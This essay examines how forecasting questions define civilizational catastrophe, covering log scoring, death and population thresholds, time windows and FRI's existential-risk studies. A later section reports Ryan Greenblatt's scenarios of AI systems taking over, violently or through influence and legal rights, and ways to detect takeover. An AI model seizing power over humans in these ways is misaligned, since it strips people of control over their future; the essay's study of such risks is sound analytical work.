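# Defining and attributing civilizational catastrophe in forecasting resolution criteria

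## What a catastrophe question has to settle

A catastrophe forecast is the probability someone assigns to a civilization-scale disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity. Researchers collect these forecasts to compare dangers that have little or no historical record. Most come from public forecasting platforms, where anyone can enter a probability, and from research tournaments, where a team recruits and pays forecasters. In both, forecasters answer a written question, and rules called resolution criteria determine whether it resolves YES or NO. The criteria are close to a technicality on everyday subjects, such as whether oil will pass a given price by a given day, because there is little to argue over. But people who agree that civilization might collapse can have quite different events in mind, so the meaning of a catastrophe forecast depends a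 good deal on its criteria.

### From forecast to score

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of forecasters answer questions, typically of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" Users enter a probability, revise it as news comes in, and see a community forecast, which is a median that gives recent entries more weight. Once the event has happened or the date has passed, the resolver (the person, panel or institution that applies the criteria) resolves the question by giving an answer. Forecasters get their scores only after this resolution.

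Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which in its simplest form is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the range as minus infinity, for 0% on the correct outcome, to 0, for 100% on it. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), to zero gives q = p. For example, a forecaster who believes 5% has an expected score of −0.199 if they report 5%, −0.240 if they report 1%, and −0.292 if they report 20%.

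When two forecasts of a rare event differ, their scores differ noticeably only if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, a 5% forecast gets a log score of −0.051 and a 1% forecast gets −0.010. If it does, they get −3.00 and −4.61. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Only a long run of resolved questions can show whether somebody's 5% forecasts come true about one time in twenty, and no such record exists for catastrophes.

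Some questions are voided, meaning the resolver closes them without a YES or NO answer and without scores. Metaculus has two labels for this. "Ambiguous" covers cases where the facts are too uncertain, perhaps because news reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. "Annulled", introduced in April 2023, covers cases where the question is unclear despite clear facts, usually because its writer failed to foresee what happened or assumed something false. For example, Metaculus voided a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, because Facebook had already added one before the question opened and the writer did not know.

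Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria in different but equally reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The community forecast is also worse, because it combines answers to two different questions.

### Why nobody can score "collapse"

Two forecasters can agree completely about the future and still give different answers to "Will civilization collapse by 2100?" Metaculus uses a similar question, "When will the United States collapse?", as an example of a poor one. For example, both forecasters might give 88% to a century without any great disaster, 9% to a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity and from which governments recover within thirty years, and 3% to a war after which industry never returns. One counts both disasters as collapse and answers 12%, while the other counts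 only the war and answers 3%. Their answers differ by a factor of four only because they define "collapse" differently. If the pandemic happens, the resolver must either choose one definition, which penalizes one forecaster for how they read the word, or void the question.

The vagueness is easy to overlook because both forecasters would accept NO without argument if the century is calm. It matters only if something terrible happens, which is the possibility the forecast is about.

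Metaculus suggests replacing its example with a question about the score the United States will receive in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050, which anyone could look up. But a country can lose many points for civil liberties without collapsing, so the new question is clear partly because it is no longer about collapse. Writers of catastrophe questions repeatedly face this trade-off between making a question easy to resolve and keeping it about the catastrophe itself.

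### The six parts of a usable question

A usable question must specify six things. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will cause the deaths of more than 10 million people within a five-year period. This wording specifies four of the six: the cause, the number of deaths, the period in which they must occur, and the deadline.

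| Part | What the writer has to decide | The nuclear question |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What to count: deaths, people still alive, economic output | Human deaths |
| Threshold | How large a loss qualifies | More than 10 million |
| Window and horizon | How quickly the loss must occur, and by what date | Within five years; by 2045 |
| Cause | Which events must have produced the loss | Incidents involving nuclear weapons |
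| Resolver | Who applies the criteria | Not in the sentence |
| Fallback | What happens if the data or the resolver is missing | Not in the sentence |

Any one of these can change the answer. Suppose a nuclear war in 2035 kills 4 million people at once, and a famine then kills 9 million more, spread evenly over eight years. The total of 13 million is above the 10 million threshold, but the worst five-year period has only about 9.6 million deaths, so the answer is NO. The shortfall is smaller than the likely error in any estimate of famine deaths, so the choice of resolver matters. If the resolver decides that nuclear weapons did not "cause" the famine, the count falls to 4 million. In their summary, Williams and colleagues shorten the question to the deaths of at least 10 million people before 2045, leaving out the five-year limit. Under that wording, the same war is a YES if famine deaths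 count.

Forecasting platforms supply some defaults for what a question's writer leaves out. On Metaculus, only administrators resolve questions, and if a named source has become defunct, they try to find an equivalent unless the question specifies otherwise. The platform also advises writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. Finding an equivalent works fairly well when the source is a newspaper that has closed, which is the example in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. The risk that a source will become defunct grows with the question's horizon, and a catastrophe may destroy the statistical office, the platform and the administrators around the time they are needed to resolve the question.

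### Four sets of real questions

Four projects, all of them still waiting for their main questions to resolve, have put these choices into practice.

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) is a set of linked questions on global catastrophe by 2100 and its possible causes. The number of forecasters varies widely between questions. A question on climate change and geoengineering, open since October 2018, has 279 forecasters, while one on "other risks", which Tamay (2021) added at the end of that year, has 33.

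From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty were experts and 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

In April and May 2023, FRI followed the XPT with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 participants who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might.

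FRI and Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the foundation PAX sapiens, ran the nuclear study. Between March and August 2024 they surveyed 110 nuclear weapons experts and 41 superforecasters.

No question on a catastrophe of this size has ever resolved YES. So far, FRI has been able to score only the short-range part of the XPT. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Skill at short range may not carry over to catastrophe questions. Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for forecasters who consistently beat chance comes from horizons of one to six months, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. No resolver has yet had to apply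 a catastrophe clause to a catastrophe, so the wording has not really been tested either. Much of the evidence on how criteria work therefore comes from surveys, where researchers can compare answers to different questions, and from disputes over much smaller events.

### A good definition and a resolvable one

Philosophers have worked on the related problem of defining an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that permanently ruins humanity's future. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys the candidate definitions, starting with human extinction. The extinction must be premature, because humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe. The definition must also allow for our descendants evolving into another species or moving to other planets, since neither would be a disaster in itself. Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction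 of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but then objects that this is still too narrow. A permanent world dictatorship might be about as bad, and so might a war that leaves a remnant of humanity at subsistence forever.

A broader definition includes any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether an event qualifies then depends on what happens afterward. If a dictatorship took over the world, neither the people who had just seen it happen nor a resolver in 2100 could be certain that it would last, so they could not be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

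Greaves prefers a definition in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible futures when each counts in proportion to its probability. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question, and X for humanity's immediate and painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α (E[V] − E[V given X]),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and regards 50% as reasonable too. If the future is now worth 100 in expectation and extinction would make it worth 0, an event that lowers the figure to 40 qualifies at 50% and fails at 90%.

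Greaves interprets "given C" to cover only what C would cause, not what it would merely reveal, because a discovery can lower people's estimate of how good the future will be without doing any damage. Discovering that a dictatorship is permanent, for example, would lower that estimate sharply. Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent.

This definition is a clear improvement philosophically, since people can apply it with the evidence they have at the time, but it is close to useless for a resolver. It requires a probability distribution over the whole future and a scale of value. Greaves accepts that the verdict depends on who is evaluating and when. Two competent resolvers could therefore apply the definition faithfully and reach opposite answers.

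The best-known definitions use the word "potential" instead. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Nick Bostrom's earlier definition is similar but lists extinction separately. If potential means the best future that remains possible, Greaves argues, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves potential intact, which seems wrong. Greaves argues that on the most plausible reading, potential just means expected value, which would leave a resolver no better off.

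FRI encountered this problem while preparing the adversarial collaboration. Its researchers first wanted to stay close to Ord's definition. After interviewing experts and several rounds of discussion, they still had no satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and they found the destruction of long-term potential even harder to define. Rosenberg and colleagues settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the world economy or the human population falls below a fixed level before 2100 and stays below it for a million years. Their advisers from the concerned side thought this covered enough of their worries.

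These criteria leave out some outcomes. Suppose that AI systems take control of the world, the economy grows faster than ever, and several million people live on with no say in what happens. Many people who worry about AI would call that an existential catastrophe, but the question would resolve NO. This gap affected at least one forecast, which a concerned participant lowered after shifting some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover".

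The figures also did not make the question fully checkable. A resolver in 2100 could establish that the population had fallen below the floor, but not that it would stay there for a million years. Greaves raises the same doubt about whether the dictatorship would be permanent. The team also asked the simpler question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. Survivors with a rough census could determine how many people had died, but not necessarily whether AI had killed them.

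Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. They recommend a portfolio that includes both easily resolved questions of doubtful relevance and plainly relevant questions that are hard to resolve. For questions that will not resolve for decades, they propose reciprocal scoring. Organizers split highly accurate forecasters at random into separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast, which takes days. Williams and colleagues used a version of this in the nuclear study, asking participants to predict the median expert's answer. The method avoids the wait but does not fix vague wording, because a team predicting the median answer to "Will civilization collapse?" is partly predicting how other people understand "collapse".

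Question writers in these circumstances do something that Greaves describes, though not in the context of forecasting. They replace the evaluative terms in a definition with descriptive ones that pick out the cases they think matter. The resulting definition is narrower and easier to use, and how much it leaves out depends on what one expects to happen. A question that counts deaths leaves out little for someone who fears nuclear war above all, but it misses the main danger for someone who expects AI to take over without killing most people.

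## Choosing what to count and how large a loss qualifies

Most catastrophe questions count either the people who die or the people left alive, with thresholds ranging from a million deaths to the loss of nearly everyone. In 2008, the organizers of a University of Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk polled participants about disasters that would kill 1 million people, 1 billion people, or everyone. Later projects have mostly chosen thresholds between those extremes. The table applies each threshold to the UN's projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, as reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

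| Questions | What must happen | With 8.30 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, lower threshold | 1 million deaths | 0.012% of humanity dies |
| Nuclear study | At least 10 million deaths | 0.12% dies |
| XPT, catastrophe | Deaths of more than 10% of those alive at the start | 830 million die |
| Ragnarök, catastrophe | Population falls by at least 10% | 7.47 billion remain |
| Oxford poll, upper threshold | 1 billion deaths | 12% dies |
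| Ragnarök, near-extinction | Population falls by at least 95% | 415 million remain |
| Adversarial collaboration, collapse | Under 1 million people, or a world economy under $1 trillion a year, for a million years | At most one person in 8,300 remains, or almost all output is gone |
| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people | One person in 1.7 million remains |

### Thresholds that history has already crossed

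The main advantage of a low threshold is that events of that size have happened often enough to count. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that a natural pandemic will kill a million people within ten years. Four pandemics had done so in the past century: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. That rate of 4% a year implies a 33.5% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of at least one in ten years. The forecasters' individual estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, and their combined estimate was 22%. People who disagree with that estimate can dispute specific inputs, such as whether HIV/AIDS belongs on the list when its deaths have been spread over decades.

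A fixed number of deaths becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. A billion deaths was about 15% of humanity at the time of the Oxford poll and is 12% now. It will be 10% in 2058 if the population reaches ten billion that year, as the UN projects. Samotsvety allowed for this with a second calculation, which counted the years in which pandemics killed more than 0.0118% of the people then alive. A million deaths would be that share of the population projected for 2029.

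A fixed number of deaths suits some questions better than a share of the population. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought the risk of nuclear catastrophe was spread fairly evenly over five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and between the two Koreas. A war in one of those regions could kill tens of millions of people, but far fewer than 10% of humanity unless a worldwide famine followed. A threshold of 10%, or 830 million deaths, would have made the study mainly about nuclear winter and all-out war between the countries with the largest arsenals.

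The disadvantage of a low threshold is that many qualifying events come nowhere near ending civilization. COVID-19 killed well over a million people, but governments, trade and universities survived it. Readers can therefore infer little about the risk of collapse from a 22% chance of another such pandemic. A question with a low threshold is most useful alongside one with a higher threshold, because forecasters can check the first against history and must then estimate how often the smaller disaster would grow into the larger one.

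### The 10% line and the historical record

The 10% threshold excludes the worst events of the twentieth century. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, according to the figure Williams and colleagues use in their comparison of earlier surveys. That was roughly 3.5% of the 2.3 billion people alive when it began. The 1918–20 influenza pandemic killed 3–6% of the world's population, according to the Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk*. Even if both had struck the same population within the same five years, their combined toll of 6.5–9.5% would have fallen short of the threshold.

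The Black Death is the one familiar event that comes close to qualifying. *Global catastrophic risk* puts its toll at about 10% of the world's population, so whether it qualifies depends on which historian's estimate the resolver accepts. Its main wave also lasted about seven years, so a five-year limit would probably exclude it even if the toll were slightly over 10%.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compiled lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. Since 1500, eleven events lasting less than a decade have each killed at least 1% of humanity, or about one every 50 years. Above 1%, the frequency of events is roughly inversely proportional to their size, so an event that kills 10% should occur about a tenth as often,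 or once every 500 years.

At that rate, the chance of at least one such event between now and 2100 is about 14%. The community forecast on the main Ragnarök question, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), is 35%, from 413 forecasters. The Ragnarök criteria are stricter than Steinhardt's, since they allow five years instead of ten and count population instead of deaths. The community therefore seems to consider this century considerably more dangerous than the average of the last five.

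The 14% is only a rough estimate. Steinhardt's rate for 10% events comes largely from a curve fitted to smaller events, and he suspects that records of earlier centuries are incomplete. Most of the events on his list also happened before nuclear weapons, antibiotics or modern agriculture. But a forecaster can start from this figure and explain why the future risk should be higher or lower. A 1% threshold would give a firmer starting point, because eleven events support it. That threshold would now mean about 83 million deaths, close to the toll of the Second World War, which is hard to dismiss as too small to matter. A 2015 survey of national security experts used almost the same threshold, a nuclear conflict that would cause more deaths than that war.

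### Why a tenth of humanity can die without a 10% fall in population

The XPT's catastrophe questions and the main Ragnarök question both use a 10% threshold and a five-year limit, but they measure different losses. The XPT counted attributable deaths, meaning deaths judged to result from a stated cause. The Ragnarök question counts net decline, the fall in total population after counting births and deaths from all causes, so a large number of births can offset a large number of deaths.

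Our World in Data gives 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025, a gain of 69 million people in a year. These figures come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, the twenty-eighth edition of the UN Population Division's estimates and projections. Write P for the population at the start, b for annual births, d for annual ordinary deaths, t for the number of years, and X for the excess deaths, those above the ordinary number. The population at the end is

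P + t(b − d) − X,

so a net decline of at least 10% requires

X ≥ 0.1P + t(b − d).

Suppose that a series of famines and epidemics causes just over 830 million excess deaths, spread evenly over five years. That is more than 10% of the 8.30 billion people alive at the start, so an XPT-style question resolves YES. But births exceed ordinary deaths by 345 million over the same period, so the population falls by only 485 million, or 5.8%, and a question about a 10% net decline resolves NO. (If births and ordinary deaths shrink along with the population, the fall is slightly larger but stays below 6.5%.) A 10% net decline in five years would require 1,175 million excess deaths, or 14.2% of the starting population.

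The result depends heavily on births, which usually fall during a famine or a long war.

| Births during the five years | Excess deaths needed for a 10% net decline | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 132 million a year, as now | 1,175 million | 14.2% |
| 66 million a year, half as many | 845 million | 10.2% |
| 63 million a year, equal to ordinary deaths | 830 million | 10.0% |
| None | 515 million | 6.2% |

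If births fall by more than about 52%, net decline becomes the easier test to meet. If a disaster left everyone infertile, 515 million excess deaths would be enough to meet it, but would fall far short of the threshold for an XPT-style count.

The speed of the disaster also affects how many deaths are needed. The Ragnarök criteria accept a decline over any period of five years or less, so the resolver may choose the period with the largest decline. If the deaths occur within a month, births have almost no time to offset them, and a YES requires about 836 million deaths, only slightly more than 830 million. If the deaths are spread over a year, it requires about 900 million. A sudden nuclear exchange therefore gets nearly the same answer under both measures, while a slow famine or a series of epidemics may not.

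The gap will also shrink over the century. Population growth is 0.83% this year, and the UN projections reported by Statistics Times show it falling to 0.5% by 2046 and below zero by 2084. A five-year disaster in the late 2020s would have to kill about 14% of humanity to cause the 10% net decline that the Ragnarök question requires. The death toll needed would fall to about 12.5% in the late 2040s and slightly less than 10% in the late 2080s.

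Attributable deaths can also exceed excess deaths. About 315 million people would die in any five years without a disaster. Suppose 100 million of the 830 million victims were so old or ill that they would have died within the period anyway. Their deaths are attributable to the disaster but are not excess deaths, so there would be only 730 million excess deaths, and the population would fall by 4.6%. The difference is largest for diseases that mainly kill the old.

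A smaller problem is that the XPT's nuclear question counted only deaths among "humans alive at the beginning of that period", so a child born in the second year who starved in the fourth would not count. Famines kill many young children, and in a slow famine these deaths could determine whether the loss reaches the threshold. A question writer who wants to include them can count everyone who dies during the period and use the starting population only to calculate the percentage.

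Net decline is easier to measure because the resolver needs only two population totals, not causes of death. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a question about catastrophe from any cause. It has little advantage for a question about one particular cause, because the resolver still has to decide which deaths that cause produced, and counting births only obscures the answer. The criteria should name the measure, because "ten percent of humanity is lost" could mean either deaths or net decline.

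### Both measures in one series

The Ragnarök series switches between net decline and attributable deaths. Its main question resolves YES if the population "decreases by at least 10%", which is net decline. A related question on when an artificial intelligence catastrophe will happen defines it as one that "claims at least 10%" of the population. This wording suggests attributable deaths, since a disaster is ordinarily said to claim the people it kills.

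Suppose that AI systems cause a billion excess deaths, spread evenly over five years. The deaths amount to 12% of humanity, so the question about timing resolves to a date. But the population has fallen by only 655 million, or 7.9%, which does not count as a catastrophe under the main question.

This seems unintentional, and most forecasters probably never noticed, but it matters to anyone who combines the forecasts. They usually multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that AI causes it, given that one occurs, and may then use the timing question to spread the result over the century. The multiplication is valid only if "catastrophe" means the same thing at each step.

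### Near-extinction and extinction

For most causes, the Ragnarök series also has a question on whether the catastrophe would go on to reduce the population by 95% or more within 25 years. The XPT used a much lower threshold, treating a population below 5,000 as equivalent to extinction. A 95% fall would leave about 415 million people, and the risk of the survivors dying out from bad harvests, disease and inbreeding becomes serious only when tens of thousands or fewer remain. People have lived for thousands of years without modern technology, and the survivors of a sudden disaster would at first have leftover food, tools and buildings to use.

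The figure of 5,000 has some biological basis. One review of published estimates found that the median minimum viable population across species, meaning the smallest likely to persist in the wild, was 4,169 individuals. Humans might need fewer people if they planned marriages or altered genes, and more if the disaster had also ruined the climate. A threshold of 5,000 is still more practical than zero as a substitute for extinction, because no one has to establish that the last person has died.

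The argument for asking about such extreme losses is that a 10% threshold can rank the dangers wrongly for someone who cares mainly about extinction. Hadshar, in an account of the XPT's AI questions written with FRI, reports that superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a median 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, compared with 2.13% for AI. The order reversed for extinction, with medians of 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

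Participants in the Oxford poll made a similar distinction between two nuclear dangers. Their median estimate of the chance that nuclear wars would kill a million people by 2100 was 30%, and for a billion it was 10%. For nuclear terrorism, the estimates were 15% and 1%. These medians make war twice as likely as terrorism to kill a million people, but ten times as likely to kill a billion. A poll with a single threshold would not have shown that participants thought war had much more potential to escalate.

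The historical record can't show how often human extinction happens, but researchers infer an upper limit from the fact that humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural dangers had been likely to kill everyone, our species would probably not have lasted so long. *Global catastrophic risk* reports that this argument puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.5% by 2100. The limit does not apply to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which have all existed for less than a century. Forecasts at this threshold depend almost entirely on arguments about how everyone could die, such as whether anything would seek out and kill people in remote places.

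### Counting output and money

The adversarial collaboration set its two floors for "unrecoverable collapse" at a population of 1 million and an annual world GDP of $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars. World output in 2022 was roughly $100 trillion, so the economic criterion requires a fall of about 99%.

The economic criterion covers a case that the population criterion misses. At a dollar a day per person, $1 trillion a year would support about 2.7 billion people. A world of two billion subsistence farmers with no prospect of recovery would therefore count as collapsed, even though its population was two thousand times the population criterion's floor. Many people would agree that civilization had ended there, but a death count might not show it, particularly if the decline had taken a century.

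Criteria that combine deaths with money are harder to get right, because they imply an exchange rate between the two. A question on the prediction market Manifold about an AI disaster costing $1 billion explicitly counts each death as $10 million of damage. Another Manifold question requires 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage, which implies a rate of $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the first question's rate. The damage criterion is so much easier to meet than the death criterion that the second question is mainly about expensive accidents.

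FRI's participants faced a similar inconsistency. Rosenberg and colleagues list one question about an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. Their next question, about escalating disasters, begins with an event that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage. The death threshold is the same, but the financial threshold is ten times lower, and a large computer failure that killed nobody could meet it.

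Financial criteria also need to define damage. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value. That loss was not a disaster on the scale of a million deaths, but a question with a threshold of $1 trillion in damage "caused by AI" could arguably have resolved YES. Manifold's $1 billion question avoids this problem by counting only direct damage and excluding falls in share prices.

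### Who counts as human

A population threshold also depends on whom the resolver counts. This hardly matters for a question about the next ten years, but the collapse criteria run for a million years, long enough for people's descendants to become very different from us. The main Ragnarök question settles part of the problem by including people who live off Earth. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote a definition of "human" into their criteria.

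Their definition counts a biological creature as human if it meets any one of three criteria: it descends from the humans of 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births; it could mate with a human of 2022 and produce viable offspring; or at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors, drawn at random from major universities in 2022, would identify it as belonging to the genus *Homo*.

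The ancestry test ensures that evolution never counts as extinction, so if our descendants become a new species over a few hundred thousand years, they still count as human. The mating test also counts people who lack the required chain of births, such as a population grown from stored embryos in artificial wombs, provided they have not changed too much. The imaginary-professors test covers creatures that are recognizably human but fail the other two tests.

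All three tests apply only to biological creatures, so a digital copy of a person's mind never counts as human. Without an exception, it would count as human extinction if all humans chose to become digital entities. The criteria therefore state that this outcome is not an existential catastrophe.

The exception strictly applies only if all humans choose to become digital. Suppose that 8 billion people do so but 600,000 refuse, and that the refusers and their descendants never number more than a million. The biological population is then below the floor, so under a literal reading of the criteria this would count as an unrecoverable collapse if it lasted, even though nobody had died or lost anything against their will. It would not count as a catastrophe if the remaining 600,000 had also chosen to become digital.

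The word "choose" is also open to dispute. People might become digital because it was the only way to keep a job, or because AI systems had made the air unbreathable. Under the criteria, a panel of researchers at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, would decide such cases. Some of the skeptical participants thought humans and AI might gradually merge in a way that did not fit the criteria neatly. The panel would then have to decide, without guidance from the criteria, how much of a person can be machine before the person stops being a biological creature.

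### Takeovers that leave people alive

After FRI published the study, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection to its definition of collapse. He estimated that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He argued that in a typical takeover, the technology that let AI systems seize power would make the economy grow enormously rather than shrink, and that whoever ended up in control would probably keep some humans alive.

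Greenblatt described several takeovers of this kind. AI systems might seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny fraction of the world's resources, which could still be enough to live well. They might gain influence over a powerful country, extend it through ordinary diplomacy and trade, and never have a reason to kill on a large scale. Or they might obtain legal rights, compete peacefully, and gradually earn most of the world's wealth. Greenblatt acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions would be, since everyone alive today could live out their lives in comfort. He counts them as existential catastrophes because humanity would have lost control of its long-term future.

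One of his cases concerns the population floor. AI systems might kill nearly everyone, leaving fewer than a million people alive, but freeze some bodies and keep the means to restore the species. If they later revived the human population, it would not have stayed below a million for a million years, so the question would resolve NO even though the disaster had killed more than 99.9% of humanity.

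FRI replied that its definition had captured much of the risk that the concerned participants had in mind. At the end of the study, the median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The skeptics' median was about eight times higher under the easier criterion, but the gap between the groups remained wide, so the dispute was not mainly over whether a few people would survive.

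This is good evidence about those 22 participants, but it answers only part of the objection. The 60% threshold still counts deaths, so Greenblatt's violent takeover would meet it only if about 5 billion people died, and his peaceful ones would never meet it. The concerned participants may have expected bloodier takeovers than he does. If so, the definition worked for this group but would work badly for people who share Greenblatt's expectations. Someone who gives takeover a 40% chance and thinks a quarter of takeovers end in collapse as FRI defines it would answer 10% and look half as worried as the median concerned participant.

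FRI acknowledged that it had not found a good way to ask about AI takeover. It asked participants in what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. But FRI called the question highly imperfect, because people might freely choose to let AI advisers run things, and some participants did not regard displacement as a bad outcome.

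Greenblatt proposed asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. FRI thought this promising and agreed that AI control over resources and power was the quantity to define. An advantage of the test is that it applies even when nobody has been harmed. But it would also cover AI systems that people had deliberately and sensibly put in charge, so Greenblatt added that the systems must either not be successors that humans intended or be badly misaligned with the intentions of those who appointed them. A resolver would then have to judge what the systems could do, what goals they had, and what their makers would have thought of them, which is much harder than comparing two population totals.

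## Setting the time window

A catastrophe question usually has a horizon, the date by which the catastrophe must have happened, and a window, the period within which the loss must reach the threshold. "A tenth of humanity dies by 2100" has a horizon but no window, so the deaths could accumulate over the rest of the century. If the writer adds "within any five years", the same number of people must die about fifteen times as fast.

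Most of these questions use a rolling window, which can start on any day before the horizon. Fixed calendar periods would split some disasters between two periods. For example, a war might kill 6% of humanity in 2028–29 and another 6% in 2030–31. A question about the periods 2025–29 and 2030–34 would resolve NO, while a rolling five-year window would count the full 12%.

### What a short window is for

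A short window mainly prevents ordinary demographic change from resolving the question. According to *Long-term population projections* (2024), all the leading projections show the world population peaking in the second half of this century and then declining. Without a window, a question about a 10% fall in population might eventually resolve YES because several generations had chosen to have fewer children.

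The window also gives the catastrophe a date. The Ragnarök question on the timing of an AI catastrophe resolves to the first day on which AI has killed 10% of humanity within five years or less. A sixty-year population decline has no comparable date, and a resolver would struggle to separate one cause from everything else that happened in that time.

Questions that count deaths also need a time window because any common cause of death will eventually kill a tenth of humanity. A disease responsible for a quarter of today's deaths would kill 79 million people in five years, just under 1% of the population, but in 53 years it would kill more than 830 million, a tenth of today's population. Cardiovascular disease already kills at roughly this rate and isn't considered a civilizational catastrophe.

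### A 45% loss that resolves NO

A short window also excludes slow collapses. Suppose a population of 10 billion shrinks by 2% a year for 30 years. It ends at 10 × 0.98³⁰ = 5.45 billion, a loss of about 45%. But it falls by only 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% in every five-year period, so a question about a 10% fall in any five years resolves NO.

The dividing line is an annual decline of about 2.1%, the rate r at which (1 − r)⁵ = 0.9. A world whose population shrinks at that rate for five years and then recovers resolves YES, though it lost only a tenth of its people. The world that loses 45% misses the 10% threshold by less than half a percentage point, well within the likely error of a population estimate made during a collapse.

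This result applies to net population decline, but a question that counts attributable deaths could still resolve YES. If births and ordinary deaths continued at today's rates, a disaster would have to kill about 2.8% of the population each year for the population to shrink by 2% a year. Over five years, those deaths would total 13.6% of the starting population.

### Could low fertility cross the line?

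In the UN's main projection, low fertility shrinks the population by far less than 2.1% a year. Our World in Data (2024) reports a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084, and the UN (2024) expects about 10.2 billion at the end of the century, a fall of roughly 1% in sixteen years. The population falls faster in projections with lower fertility. IntelliNews' *Global population growth is slowing* describes a UN scenario with a peak of just under 10 billion in the early 2060s and about 9 billion in 2100. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, published in *The Lancet* in 2020, projects a similar fall, from 9.73 billion in 2064 to 8.79 billion in 2100. That is a decline of 0.28% a year, or 1.4% in five years, about a seventh of what the question requires.

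Fertility has since fallen faster than demographers expected. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *The Luxury of Children*, argues that world fertility dropped below replacement in 2025 and that the population will peak around 2055. Campanario (2026), in *La carambola a tres bandas de la economía del cambio demográfico*, expects the population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056 and then decline rapidly. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that once the decline begins, "it may happen fast."

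How fast a population shrinks depends on how far fertility falls. Replacement is about 2.1 children per woman, and a generation is about 30 years, or six five-year periods. A population that loses 10% every five years keeps 0.9⁶ = 53% of its people per generation, which corresponds to 53% of replacement fertility, or about 1.1 children per woman. South Korea is already below that level. For the world population to shrink this fast, global fertility would have to fall that low and stay there for decades, because a population with many young adults keeps producing births for a while even when each of them has few children.

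Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculated how the world's population would change if fertility kept falling. The number of young children per adult of childbearing age fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and they assumed it would fall by the same percentage every five years indefinitely. The population then declines by 6% in the first 50 years and by 63.4% in the next 50. The later decline averages 2% a year, almost exactly the rate in the example above, and interpolating between their figures puts the crossing of the 2.1% line just after 2100. Their assumption is extreme, since it implies about 0.7 children per woman worldwide by 2099. Low fertility alone is therefore very unlikely to resolve a question with a 2100 horizon, though the risk is higher for a question that runs to 2150.

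Swanson and Tayman also calculated that if births had stopped in 2024, the population would fall by 18.8% in 20 years and by 30.9% in the next 20, an average of 5% and then 9% every five years. It would probably not fall by 10% within five years until about 2060. A question that required such a net decline would therefore stay open for some 35 years after human extinction had become certain.

### Why the XPT left out climate change

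FRI did not ask XPT participants about catastrophe or extinction from climate change, in large part because of the time window. The experts it consulted thought the harm would be too slow and indirect to kill 10% of humanity within five years. In pilot interviews, climate experts also said they would give extinction from climate change an extremely low probability.

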